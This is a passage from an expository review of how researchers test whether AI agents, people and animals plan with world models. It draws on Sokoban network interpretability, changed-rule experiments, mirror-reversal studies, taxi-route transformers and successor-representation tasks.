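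The kernels' offsets encode the rule of the game. When the agent pushes a box right from column $x-1$, the box arrives in column $x$, so the next push has to start there. The "up" channels have a matching kernel that draws on the square below. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, although nobody built one into the network.

Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker than the straight ones, so a path keeps going straight until something stops it. At a wall, the channel becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative values back along the path, erasing it until another route can replace it. In one level, the team forced the negative values near a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit in 512 levels. It stopped the erasure 85% of the time in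 channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, and 49% of the time in channels for nearer pushes, where negative values also have other uses.

### Does the network compare alternatives?

The team also found in the weights a mechanism for choosing between routes, which the 2024 study had failed to find. When a box has two possible routes, both can be active in the network at first, and each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. When the team cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

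However, the network compares routes crudely and doesn't seem to calculate a length or path cost for either one. The team started it with two partly filled-in routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. It normally chooses the shorter route because paths grow by about one square per update, so the shorter one usually connects first.

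This still counts as planning under the definition, because the network works out where pushes would take a box, discards routes that run into walls and settles on one of the survivors, all at the time of choice. The team makes the stronger claim that the network is a real example of the kind of learned optimizer Hubinger and colleagues described, one that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. The search is well supported, but the objective is less clear, because the activations that supposedly represent a plan's value leave out its length, even though training penalised every step.

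Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Shifting the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. Twenty-one channels have no label. The team did find the main structures in four more networks that they trained separately, so those structures are not peculiar to one training run.

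It is an open question whether other agents plan like this. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and in Sokoban a push affects only nearby squares, completely predictably. This makes a plan easy for researchers to find and probably easy for the network to learn. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, which has no memory, and preliminary signs in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

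### What this implies for changed rules

In the small grid, one rule covered every map: the agent moves by $d(a)$ if the square it would enter is free in the map $m$. The Sokoban network also appears to keep $m$ and $d$ separate, taking $m$ from the picture of the board at every step while $d$ is fixed in its weights. This would explain why the network could reroute a box around a new wall. This separation also suggests that a frozen network would keep planning by the old rules after a law change.

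Suppose boxes now slide until they hit something. A box stands in column 3, its target is in column 5, and the nearest wall is in column 8. The kernels would still produce a plan to push right from columns 3 and 4. The first push would send the box past the target to column 7, where the wall would prevent the agent from getting behind it to push it back. The network would replan from the box's new position, but its kernels would still plan as if each push moved a box one square. Its memory might in principle let it adapt during a level, but the rules never changed in training, so it had no opportunity to learn how.

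Swapping the controls would break a different part of the network. A box pushed right still moves right, whichever button the agent presses, so the planned routes would still be correct. The error would come at the last stage, where the network turns "move right" into a button press. Taufeeque and colleagues located this stage in 2025. They could make the agent take a different action 99.7% of the time by editing the four channels that feed the final choice. So both rule changes could reduce the agent's score to zero, even though one makes its model of the boxes wrong and the other makes only its model of the buttons wrong.

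These predictions are inferences from the weights. A brief search turned up no test of these networks under changed Sokoban rules. One would be worth running, because the experimenter could examine the agent's plan as well as its score. With sliding boxes, an agent acting from habit and a planner with an outdated model might both lose the level after one push. If the network's memory still showed a coherent route from column 3 to column 5, that would suggest the agent was a planner.

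The network can also fail on new layouts where its rule still applies. In the 2025 team's tests, it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Tests on other large boards showed that the activations weaken as a path gets longer, so a long plan fades before it is complete. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. A tester who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that the network had memorised small boards.

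### Replacing a model with random weights

Researchers found parts of a world model in the DRC, which was not designed to have one. An agent can also have an explicit model and succeed without needing it. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) checked for this with a simulated robot arm in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*. In their system, an encoder that others had trained on video turns camera images into numbers, and a predictor learns how the arm's actions change those numbers. A planner then tries 100 action sequences in the predictor, refines the best ten over three rounds, carries out the first few actions and plans again. It aims for a series of intermediate images from an expert's demonstration.

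For the control, they replaced the trained predictor with one with random weights and kept everything else the same, including the encoder, the target images and the amount of search. The table gives successes out of 30 attempts.

| Encoder | View | Task | Trained predictor | Untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | clear | open a drawer | 30 | 0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | clear | close a door | 28 | 27 |
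| V-JEPA 2.1 | snow | close a door | 28 | 0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | clear | open a drawer | 14 | 0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | clear | close a door | 7 | 0 |

In the second row, a model-based planner closes the door 28 times out of 30, and its learned model makes no measurable difference. An arm that moved at random never succeeded, so luck doesn't explain the result. Alrasheed and colleagues think that with a clear view, the planner can close a door by greedily matching each target image in turn, and they don't count this result as evidence of world modelling. The trained system could have managed without its model, though it may still use it.

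With snow obscuring the picture, replacing the trained predictor with a random one cut success at the same task from 28 to 0. Snow may not be what made the model necessary, because the two rows use different encoders, and with VideoMAEv2 the door task depended on the predictor even in a clear view. Using a random predictor also differs from having no model, because it gives the planner false predictions, which may be worse than none. Still, the zeros show that the planner can't do these tasks with only its encoder, target images and search.

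Snow changes only the picture, not the rules, but the same control would be useful in a test of changed rules. If a robot handled reversed controls as well with an untrained predictor as with a trained one, its success would not be evidence that it used a model. An experimenter could also swap in a predictor trained under the new rules, changing nothing else. If the robot failed with the old predictor and succeeded with the new one, only the model could explain the difference.

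## Does failure show that there was no model? Reversed controls and outdated models

In the small grid, a planner with an outdated model fails when the controls are swapped without warning, and so does an agent that acts from habit. A corridor example, small enough to work through by hand, shows which planners recover and how an agent can pass the same test without planning.

### Five agents in a reversed corridor

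The corridor has seven cells, numbered from left to right. The agent starts in cell 4, and entering cell 7 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. During training, "right" adds 1 to the cell number and "left" subtracts 1, except in cell 1, where a wall blocks "left". For the test, the experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions without signaling the change. The discount factor is 0.9, as in the small grid, so the best possible return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which the agent earns by choosing "left" three times.

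The simplest agent always presses "right" in every cell. It moves from cell 4 to 3, 2 and 1, then pushes against the wall forever.

Another agent plans, but its model is outdated and its weights are frozen. It predicts that three presses of "right" will take it through cells 5 and 6 to the goal. The first press takes it to cell 3 instead, so it plans again from there with the same model, and its new plan is four presses of "right". It makes the same moves as the previous agent and ends up against the same wall.

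A planner that corrects its model can also have trouble reaching the goal if the model is a table with a separate entry for each cell and button. After the first press, the agent records that "right" leads from 4 to 3. But it hasn't tried "left" there, so the table still has "left" leading from 4 to 3 as well. According to the table, the agent can't leave the left half of the corridor, so the goal is unreachable. Its next press depends on how it chooses between actions that look equally useless. If it defaults to "right", it gets stuck at the wall. If it defaults to "left", it reaches the goal in nine presses, though the goal seems unreachable twice more along the way because the entries for cells 5 and 6 are also out of date.

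The fourth agent's model has one control setting $c$ for the whole corridor:

$$x' = x + c\,d(a), \qquad d(\text{right}) = 1,\quad d(\text{left}) = -1.$$

It starts with $c = 1$. When "right" takes it from 4 to 3, only $c = -1$ fits, and this corrects the prediction for every cell at once. It then presses "left" four times and reaches the goal on its fifth press overall, for a return of 0.656.

The last agent is a recurrent policy, a network with memory, trained with normal controls in half of its episodes and swapped controls in the other half. The best strategy is to press "right" once, switch buttons if that moved the agent left, and then keep pressing the button that works. This also takes five presses. The agent never has to predict where a button will lead, so this strategy is a habit, though it depends on what has just happened.

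| Agent | Plans? | Cells visited | Presses to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen habit | no | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, … | never |
| Planner, outdated model | yes | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, … | never |
| Planner, separate entry for each cell | yes | 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6, 7 (if it defaults to "left") | 9, or never |
| Planner, one control setting | yes | 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| Recurrent policy trained on both settings | no | 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |

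One of the two agents that are certain to fail plans, and so does one of the two that arrive in five presses. The other agent in each pair doesn't plan.

The single control setting can also be a disadvantage. Suppose the experimenter swaps the buttons only in cell 4. The fourth agent presses "right", lands in 3 and concludes that all the controls are reversed. It then presses "left", lands in 2 and concludes that they are normal again. It walks back to 4, presses "right" and repeats the cycle forever. This agent has a model, updates it after every surprise and plans with it, but never reaches the goal because its model can't represent a swap in only one cell.

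Engineers build agents like the recurrent policy on purpose. *LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier examples. RL² (2016) trains a policy on many tasks and lets the policy's memory carry over between episodes. Rapid Motor Adaptation (2021), a system for legged robots, estimates the physical conditions from recent movements and passes the estimate to a policy. The robot uses this information about how the world responds, but it doesn't have to compare the predicted results of different steps.

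### Planners whose rules changed

The Atari studies tested only model-free agents. Three studies from late 2026 tested agents that certainly plan with a learned model by changing the environment's rules.

The agent in *JEPA-TTT* plans much like Alrasheed and colleagues' robot arm, by trying out action sequences in a learned predictor, but it estimates the score of each predicted outcome instead of aiming for target images. After the rules change, only the predictor learns, while the vision system, the score estimates and the planner stay fixed. *JEPA-TTT* tests two law changes in each of four tasks, with scores from 0 to 1.

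| Task | What changed | Before | After, old model | After, updated model (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in the next room | direction of travel turns by up to 75°, depending on horizontal position | 0.804 | 0.557 | 0.799 |
| Reach a goal in the next room | the same, depending on both coordinates | 0.804 | 0.211 | 0.799 |
| Move a two-jointed arm into position | motor commands turn by up to 155° | 1.000 | 0.367 | 0.758 |
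| Move a two-jointed arm into position | motor commands turn by up to 165° | 1.000 | 0.369 | 0.688 |
| Move a robot arm above a cube | commands for each direction affect the others | 0.644 | 0.257 | 0.628 |
| Move a robot arm above a cube | directions trade places, with a delay | 0.644 | 0.172 | 0.643 |
| Push a T-shaped block onto a target | pusher moves at 90° to its command | 0.268 | 0.080 | 0.490 |
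| Push a T-shaped block onto a target | block moves at 90° to the push | 0.268 | 0.127 | 0.619 |

On average, the score fell from 0.679 to 0.267 with the old model and returned to 0.678 with the updated one. The first and last figures match so closely partly by luck, because the agent ended up much better at pushing the block, which it had done poorly before the change, but never fully recovered with the two-jointed arm. The last column also gives the best of ten evaluations, and the average over the whole learning period was 0.571. The pattern is still clear in the second row, where the updated model's prediction error was 98.5% lower and the score returned almost exactly to its old level. More practice doesn't explain the recovery, since 500 extra episodes under the original rules raised the average only from 0.679 to 0.691.

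The low scores in the fourth column therefore come from an agent that planned with a model the whole time, but the model's predictions put the candidate plans in the wrong order. The researchers show cases in which the old model ranks one plan above another, but the second plan does better in the real environment and the updated model ranks it higher.

Recovery took up to 500 episodes, so a shorter test might have missed it. In a separate comparison, the researchers let the predictor learn during each episode but restored its original weights after each one. The average best score was 0.289, against 0.729 when the learning carried over. A planner that updates its model can look much like one that doesn't when each episode is judged separately.

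LeMémoire, Pinon and colleagues' planner, adapts without changing its weights. It stores each action with its result, and a second network condenses this memory into a short code that describes the current rules. The predictor takes this code as an extra input. In the block-pushing task, an existing planner without this memory succeeded 87.3% of the time under the usual rules. Under conditions more extreme than any in LeMémoire's training, such as very high friction or a long delay in the controls, the existing planner succeeded 54.3% of the time and LeMémoire 72.3%. LeMémoire had also been trained under many different rules, but this doesn't explain its lead, because a network with the same training and no memory succeeded only 50.3% of the time.

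A planner can do worse with the wrong memory than with none. When two things changed at once, the planner succeeded 53.2% of the time with its own memory, 40.0% with an empty one and 19.8% with one from a world with different rules. Under the more extreme single changes, however, another world's memory was slightly better than an empty one, and it tended to help when both worlds differed from the usual one in similar ways. Outdated memories also hurt performance when the rules changed every 25 episodes. A planner that read only its last 50 transitions succeeded 66.3% of the time, 9.6 percentage points more than one that read its whole memory, and it needed about nine episodes to recover from each change.

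GCBC, one of the study's comparison agents, is similar to the habit in the corridor. It is a policy that chooses an action directly from the current image and an image of the goal, without search. Trained only under the usual rules, it succeeded at block-pushing 87.3% of the time, the same rate as the existing planner. The table shows how often each agent succeeded once the rules changed.

| Rules | Planner, old model | Policy without search | Planner with memory |
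|---|---|---|---|
| Within the range of LeMémoire's training | 64.9% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Outside that range | 54.3% | 62.3% | 72.3% |
| New kinds of change | 76.5% | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| Two changes at once | 32.7% | 27.7% | 53.2% |

The first row includes the usual rules as one of its seven conditions. Neither of the first two agents is consistently better. Outside the training range, the planner fails 45.7% of the time and the policy 37.7%. If we see a single failure there and don't know which of the two agents produced it, the odds that it was the planner rise by a factor of $45.7/37.7 \approx 1.2$, so the failure is weak evidence for planning. This wouldn't hold for every pair of agents, and these two also have different vision systems, but it shows that the usual reading of failure as evidence against a model can be wrong.

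*Scaling to Adapt* isolates the effect of information about the rules. It tests a planner with frozen weights in grids that combine two familiar motion rules in a way that did not occur in training. The researchers give the planner 256 examples of actions and their results, then have it try to reach a goal.

| Examples given to the planner | Reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| From the right rules, same map | 42.3% |
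| From the right rules, different map | 40.8% |
| From the wrong rules, same map | 2.4% |
| From the right rules, with actions matched to the wrong results | 7.4% |

The network, the search and the tasks were the same in every row. The planner needed examples of which action led to which result, and examples from another map were almost as useful as those from its own.

Even with the right examples, it failed more than half the time. In a second environment, where the agent has to fetch a key to open a door, the researchers traced many of the failures to the agent's learned estimate of the distance to the goal. They kept the predictions and the search but replaced this estimate with exact distances, using a library of images to identify the state each prediction represented. The larger models then succeeded nearly every time. Their predictions had been good enough to reach the goal, but the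 agent had misjudged which predicted outcomes were close to it.

### People under mirror-reversed vision

People can plan, so testing them is a useful way to check whether failure shows that there was no model. In a typical experiment, a person reaches for a target while watching a cursor that normally follows their hand, which they cannot see.

Suppose the target is 10° to the right of straight ahead, and the hand moves at an angle $h$, with rightward angles positive. One display rotates the cursor's path 20° to the left, so the cursor moves at $h - 20$. Another mirrors the path, so the cursor moves at $-h$. In both cases, a reach straight at the target sends the cursor to −10°, which is 20° too far left, and the natural correction is to aim 20° further right, at $h = 30$. With the rotation, this puts the cursor on the target, but with the mirror, it sends the cursor to −30° and doubles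 the error. To hit the target with the mirror, the hand must aim left, at $h = -10$.

If a person corrects a fraction $\eta$ of the error $e$ each time, the remaining error is

$$(1-\eta)\,e \ \text{ with the rotation}, \qquad (1+\eta)\,e \ \text{ with the mirror}.$$

Practice therefore makes performance worse under the mirror, unless the person changes how they correct. Abdelghani and Tweed (2010), in *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, explain this in terms of $\partial e/\partial u$, the rate at which the error changes with the motor command $u$. Body growth and injuries usually change the size of this quantity but not its sign, so a learner can keep using a rough estimate. A reversal changes the sign, so a learner that keeps the old estimate strengthens the commands it should weaken.

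A large rotation can have the same effect on corrections during a movement. If the display rotates the whole plane by an angle $\theta$, one correction multiplies the distance from cursor to target by $\sqrt{1 - 2\eta\cos\theta + \eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.5$, this factor is 0.56 at 20° and 1.5 at 180°. In their first experiment, Abdelghani and Tweed reversed both axes of a joystick, which is equivalent to a 180° rotation.

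Five people used a joystick to move a cursor towards a target that jumped to one side while the cursor was moving. When the joystick was reversed, they tended at first to set off in the wrong direction, and to correct in the wrong direction when the target jumped. After about 3,000 attempts, both responses were close to normal. Three of the five knew that the experiment involved a reversal and could have said which way to push, but they still needed practice to do it. The other two also learned to control the cursor, but couldn't describe the reversal afterwards.

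Small reversals are hard to learn too. *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach* (Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson, 2026) used the 20° distortions in the example above without telling participants about them. After 240 reaches, all 22 people with the rotation had learned to compensate, but only 11 of the 20 with the mirror had. Some of the other nine had adjusted in the right direction for only one of the two targets.

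The researchers also hid the cursor and asked participants to reach straight for the target, ignoring anything they had learned. People who had practised with the rotation still missed by about 15° to 17°, which shows that part of their adjustment was automatic. In the mirror group, this aftereffect was close to zero, even among participants who had learned the task. The researchers suggest that automatic learning needs a consistent error signal. A rotation always shifts the cursor the same way, while the mirror's error changes direction from one side of the body to the other. Participants who learned the mirror task also took longer to start each reach, as we would expect if they were working out where to aim.

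A lack of aftereffects doesn't prove that people learned through deliberate strategy. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, attribute over 90% of mirror learning to such strategy, based on experiments that asked people where they intended to aim. Mirror learning also suffers when people have to do a second task at the same time. But strategy can't be the whole explanation, because participants in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* (2021) learned to follow a constantly moving target under a mirror, with little time to work out each aim. They also showed no aftereffects, and the researchers concluded that they had built a new way of controlling the cursor.

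Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, suggest that adapting to a rotation may only require the motor system to change the value of something it already represents, whereas adapting to a mirror may require it to learn a new structure. The corridor agent with a single control setting had this structure from the start, and one press was enough because reversal was one of the setting's two possible values. People adapting to a mirror are more like an agent that has to discover that such a setting exists.

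How people receive feedback also affects how many of them fail. In *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* (2025), 42 of 50 people learned a mirror reversal when they saw their error directly, but only 33 of 71 did when they received it as a number. A test that treats learning the reversal as evidence of a model would therefore credit 84% of the first group with one, but only 46% of the second.

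### A taxi-route model that loses its place

An agent with an accurate, up-to-date model can still fail if it doesn't know where it is in the model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each network had to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The researchers then replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, as if the taxi had met a detour.

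A network trained on shortest routes produced valid directions for 99% of trips without detours, 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a random detour, and 8% when the chance was 10%. A network trained on random walks did far better, but it got only 51% of trips right when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal turn it rated lowest. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that its directions implied, which contained impossible streets and needed flyovers. To check that occasional errors couldn't have caused this, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent.

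Detours move the taxi but don't change the street rules, so an outdated model can't explain the failures. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found another explanation inside the network trained on random walks, which has an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited this internal position, the network usually chose the turn that suited the new location, so it uses the map.

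The trouble is that the network's records of thousands of intersections overlap. Detours push the taxi into situations that were very rare in training, late in a ride but still far from the destination, and there the signal for the current intersection weakens. The signal for another intersection can then take over, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there but isn't legal at the taxi's real position. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9% in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the test. This supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the trips still failed. (The network doesn't appear to plan its routes either. It favours legal turns that point roughly towards the destination.)

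Vafa and colleagues' interpretation is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes, or on slightly varied ones. These networks failed almost every trip in the harder detour test, and Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position at only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. So two of the three networks that failed on detours had poor maps, and the one with a good map failed least often. A very high failure rate was some evidence of a bad map, but a moderate rate was misleading.

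### What failure does rule out

An agent that keeps failing after the controls change isn't effectively using an accurate model of the new rules within the time the test allows. This failure rules out the corridor planner with a single control setting, if its model can represent the change. It rules out the recurrent policy trained on both settings just as firmly, so failure is as much evidence against some habits as against some planners. Failure doesn't show whether the agent has a model of the old rules, whether it plans, or whether it would have updated the model with more experience.

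A failure is more informative if the experimenter can correct one part of the agent and run the test again. In *JEPA-TTT*, the planner scored about 0.37 on the two-jointed arm with the old model. With a new model trained from the start on the changed rules, and newly fitted score estimates, the same planner scored 0.999, so the search could solve the task. Exact distances also fixed the failure in the key-and-door environment, and a stronger position signal partly fixed it for the taxi network.

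The same method would distinguish the first two corridor agents, whose moves are identical. If the experimenter corrects the planner's outdated model, the planner reaches the goal in three presses. The agent with the frozen habit would keep pressing "right" even if the experimenter gave it a perfect model of the corridor, because it never uses a model when it acts.

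## Does adaptation show that there was planning? Stored predictions and changed transitions

An agent that recovers after a change may not have planned. An agent acting from habit makes no predictions, and a planner makes new ones at each choice. A third kind of agent makes its predictions in advance, stores them, and looks them up when it has to choose. It copes with changed rewards as well as a planner does, but often fails when the transitions change. This is the strongest reason to change an environment's transitions as well as its rewards when testing for planning.

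### A table of future visits

The best-known stored prediction of this kind is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It is a table $M$ with a row and a column for every state. The entry $M(s,s')$ is the number of visits to $s'$ that the agent expects if it starts in $s$ and follows its usual policy, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')\ \Big|\ s_0 = s\right].$$

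Let $r$ list the reward in each state, and let $T$ hold the one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals might learn about several kinds of reward, derives the value of every state in one line:

$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \cdots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots)\,r = M r.$$

The last step separates where the agent will go from the rewards it will find there. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that an agent that has stored $M$ can value a state with a single weighted sum, whereas a planner has to work through the transitions step by step. The drawback is that the agent must store $S^2$ entries for $S$ states.

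Suppose a building has two separate paths, each three rooms long. The left path runs from L1 through L2 to L3, where there are 10 points. The right path runs from R1 through R2 to R3, where there is 1 point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the row of $M$ for L1 contains 1 for L1 itself, 0.9 for L2, 0.81 for L3 and 0 for everything on the right. The agent therefore values the two starting rooms at

$$V(\text{L1}) = 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1, \qquad V(\text{R1}) = 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81,$$

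and starts on the left.

Now the tester swaps the rewards and places the agent in L2 and R2 a few times, but never in L1 or R1. The agent learns that L3 holds 1 point and R3 holds 10. It changes two numbers in $r$ and leaves $M$ unchanged, which swaps the values of L1 and R1. The next time it chooses a starting room, it goes right. An agent that stored only the values 8.1 and 0.81 would still go left, because it has had no new experience in either starting room.

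In the other test, the rewards stay where they were, but L2 now leads to R3 and R2 leads to L3. The agent again practises only from the middle rooms. It corrects the rows of $M$ for L2 and R2, so it values L2 at 0.9 and R2 at 9. But the row for L1 still has 0.81 under L3, because the agent updates a room's row only when it passes through that room. It therefore still values L1 at 8.1, although L1 leads only to L2, which it values at 0.9. It goes left, gets 1 point instead of 10, and has a regret of 7.29.

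Psychologists call the two tests reward revaluation and transition revaluation. A planner with an updated model passes both, because it combines individual steps, such as L1 leading to L2 and L2 now leading to R3. Russek and colleagues simulated versions of both tests in a grid maze. The stored-prediction agent found the shortest path to a newly placed reward without further practice, but it walked towards a new barrier that it had met only from the adjacent square. No setting of its learning rate or other parameters made it pass the barrier test. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the successor representation with the flexibility of model-based methods, but the survey describes this flexibility as adapting to changed rewards.

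This agent doesn't plan in the sense used here, because it made its predictions earlier and only looks them up when it chooses. It still does more than follow a habit, since it compares predicted consequences, and $M$ is a coarse world model.

The agent also fails to adapt to some changes of reward, because $M$ depends on the policy. Suppose R2 has a second exit, to an empty side room that the agent never enters. If 50 points appear there, the agent can learn about them from R2, but its row for R1 predicts no visits to the side room, so the value of R1 stays at 0.81. If the agent had built $M$ while choosing exits at random, that entry would be 0.405, and the value of R1 would rise to about 20.7. This kind of test is called policy revaluation. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) found the same dependence in simulation. The table changed drastically when the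 agent learned a new best policy, but much less in a version built from longer stretches of behaviour.

### Do people store predictions?

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people both tests. In the first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and rated their preference between the opening pictures. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the links between pictures swapped, and rated the opening pictures again. Each person played 20 of these games. Preferences shifted after both kinds of change, but more after changed rewards. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) explains that no simple mixture of habit and planning predicts this difference, because habit fails both tests and planning passes both.

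In the second experiment, people steered a figure through the rooms of a castle. Of 115 recruits, 88 learned the original task well enough to be included in the analysis. After each change, they had nine practice runs from the later rooms, then made one choice from the first room. Compared with games in which nothing relevant had changed, the odds of switching to the other first move were about 22 times as high after a reward change, 10 times as high after a transition change and 12 times as high after a policy change.

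People were therefore not relying on stored predictions alone, which would have left them no better after a transition change than in the unchanged games. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with something more flexible. They considered another explanation, that people plan but learn new transitions more slowly than new rewards. The policy condition is evidence against this, because people had only a new reward to learn but did about as badly as when the transitions changed.

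The largest follow-up, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), reopens that question. It tested 520 people, half of them heavy drinkers, in a virtual bar or apartment with ten states and four paths. People first learned the best path in 24 trials. They then had nine trials that started from later states, during which they could discover a change. Finally, they made five choices from the beginning without feedback.

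Participants found it much harder to adapt to changed transitions this time. Across all participants, the odds of adapting were 25 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. This ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between individuals, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2017 figure. In the apartment, light drinkers switched no more often after a transition change than in a control condition where they had no need to switch. Heavy drinkers didn't differ from light drinkers in this respect. The gap between reward and transition changes was smaller in the bar, where both groups seemed to rely more on habit.

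But people adapted to policy changes about as well as to reward changes, which the ordinary successor representation doesn't predict. Musial and colleagues suggest that participants had stored predictions of what follows random choices. They might have learned these predictions in the first four trials, which forced them to take each path once. A planner that learns transitions slowly would produce the same pattern. When the researchers added some habit to each model, the stored-prediction model fitted the choices slightly better (125.8 against 130.9, where lower is better). They favour stored predictions but say the data can't show which explanation is right.

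The two studies found opposite effects on response time. In the picture experiment, people answered more slowly after a transition change than after a reward change, as they might if they were working out the new consequences. In the 2026 study, people answered faster after a transition change (552 milliseconds against 599) and were usually wrong. Perhaps people planned in the smaller task but found it too laborious in the larger one. Musial and colleagues add that their participants never saw an outcome that would have shown their old predictions were wrong.

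A mechanism other than a table of visits might also explain the human results. Giallanza and colleagues built a network that stores individual experiences with their context, then predicts outcomes from a weighted average of the memories that best match the current situation. It reproduced the difference between reward and transition changes in the picture task. Unequal success on the two tests is therefore good evidence that an agent isn't a perfect planner, but it only suggests that the agent uses a successor representation.

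### Passing the transition test by replay

A stored-prediction agent can pass the transition test if it has time to rehearse. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it adjusts one row of its table by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$M(s,:) \leftarrow M(s,:) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s',:) - M(s,:)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_s$ has a 1 for state $s$ and 0 elsewhere. The agent can apply this rule to a remembered move as well as to a real one, which researchers call experience replay.

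In the building, the agent has already corrected the rows for L2 and R2. Its old memories of going from L1 to L2 and from R1 to R2 are still accurate, so replaying them can extend the correction to the starting rooms. With $\alpha = 0.5$, replaying each memory once gives both starting rooms a value of 4.46. After a second replay, L1 is worth 2.63 and R1 is worth 6.28. The agent now starts on the right, although it hasn't entered either starting room since the change.

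Replay can help an agent that stores only values adapt in the same way, as it does in Dyna, and Russek and colleagues note that enough replay can match the results of planning. But if the agent keeps replaying the old move from L2 to L3, it will restore the outdated prediction.

The table shows which agents choose the correct starting room. All the agents have practised from the middle rooms after the change, and the "slow" planner has updated its rewards but not yet its transitions.

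| Agent | Rewards swapped | Transitions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | no | no |
| Stored values, after replay | yes | yes |
| Successor representation | yes | no |
| Successor representation, after replay | yes | yes |
| Planner, slow to learn transitions | yes | no |
| Planner, fully updated model | yes | yes |

Three of the candidate agents pass both tests, but only one of them plans at the time of choice. The slow planner gets the same results as the successor representation, which makes the experiments with people hard to interpret.

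An agent could also start replaying only when it reaches the choice. It would then be working out the consequences of its options as it chooses, so replay would differ little from planning. A tester can distinguish the two explanations only by controlling when the agent has time to compute. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledged that replay between the last practice run and the test could have produced the partial success after transition changes in their 2017 study.

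### A maze with moving barriers

A maze gives an experimenter more data than a single choice does, because each route contains many decisions. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) used a maze built from a 10 × 10 grid of removable floor sections. Removing sections forced detours, and putting them back opened shortcuts. The goal was hidden and stayed in the same place relative to a black wall. Nine rats ran through a physical version for chocolate milk, and 18 people navigated a virtual version for money, in which fog hid everything but the adjacent sections.

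After training on the complete floor, both species faced the same 25 layouts for ten trials each, with 45 seconds to reach the goal. People succeeded more often and took more direct routes, but the two species tended to visit the same places. Some animals and people found a nearly optimal route on their first trial in a new layout. The people, at least, can't have planned that route with an accurate map of the layout, because they hadn't yet discovered where the gaps were.

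The researchers compared these routes with three simulated agents:

- The model-free agent stored a value for each move from each square and adjusted it from experience.
- The model-based agent kept a map of which sections were present, corrected it for adjacent squares at every step, and searched for the shortest route.
- The third agent stored a successor representation, which it updated along the paths it travelled, and combined it with the location of the reward.

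The model-free agent often stayed stuck near a barrier that blocked its old route. The planner reached the goal most often, although it sometimes chose badly while its map was still out of date. The successor agent at first made errors like those of the model-free agent, but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

To find out which agent people and rats most resembled, de Cothi and colleagues made the agents follow the real routes and calculated how likely each agent was to choose every move. The successor agent fit best in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free agent fit worst overall. The researchers also let the agents find their own way and measured how close their routes came to the real ones. By this measure, people were closer to the planner in the first five trials of a layout and closer to the successor agent in the last five. The rats were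 also closest to the successor agent in the later trials.

The change in people's behaviour could mean that they plan at first and then switch to stored predictions, which take less effort. But the starting points also became harder over the ten trials, with longer and more winding routes to the goal, so the change could be due to difficulty rather than practice. On the first measure, the successor agent fitted people's behaviour best throughout.

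The planner in this comparison always knows its exact square, remembers every barrier it has seen and searches without error. A person who plans with a patchy memory would match it poorly, and might look more like an agent with partly outdated predictions. The early resemblance to a planner isn't decisive either. The researchers left replay out of all three agents so that their value estimates would not vary at random, and an agent with replay might have adapted faster to each new layout. The experiment is strong evidence against a purely model-free account of either species, but weaker evidence for stored predictions over imperfect planning.

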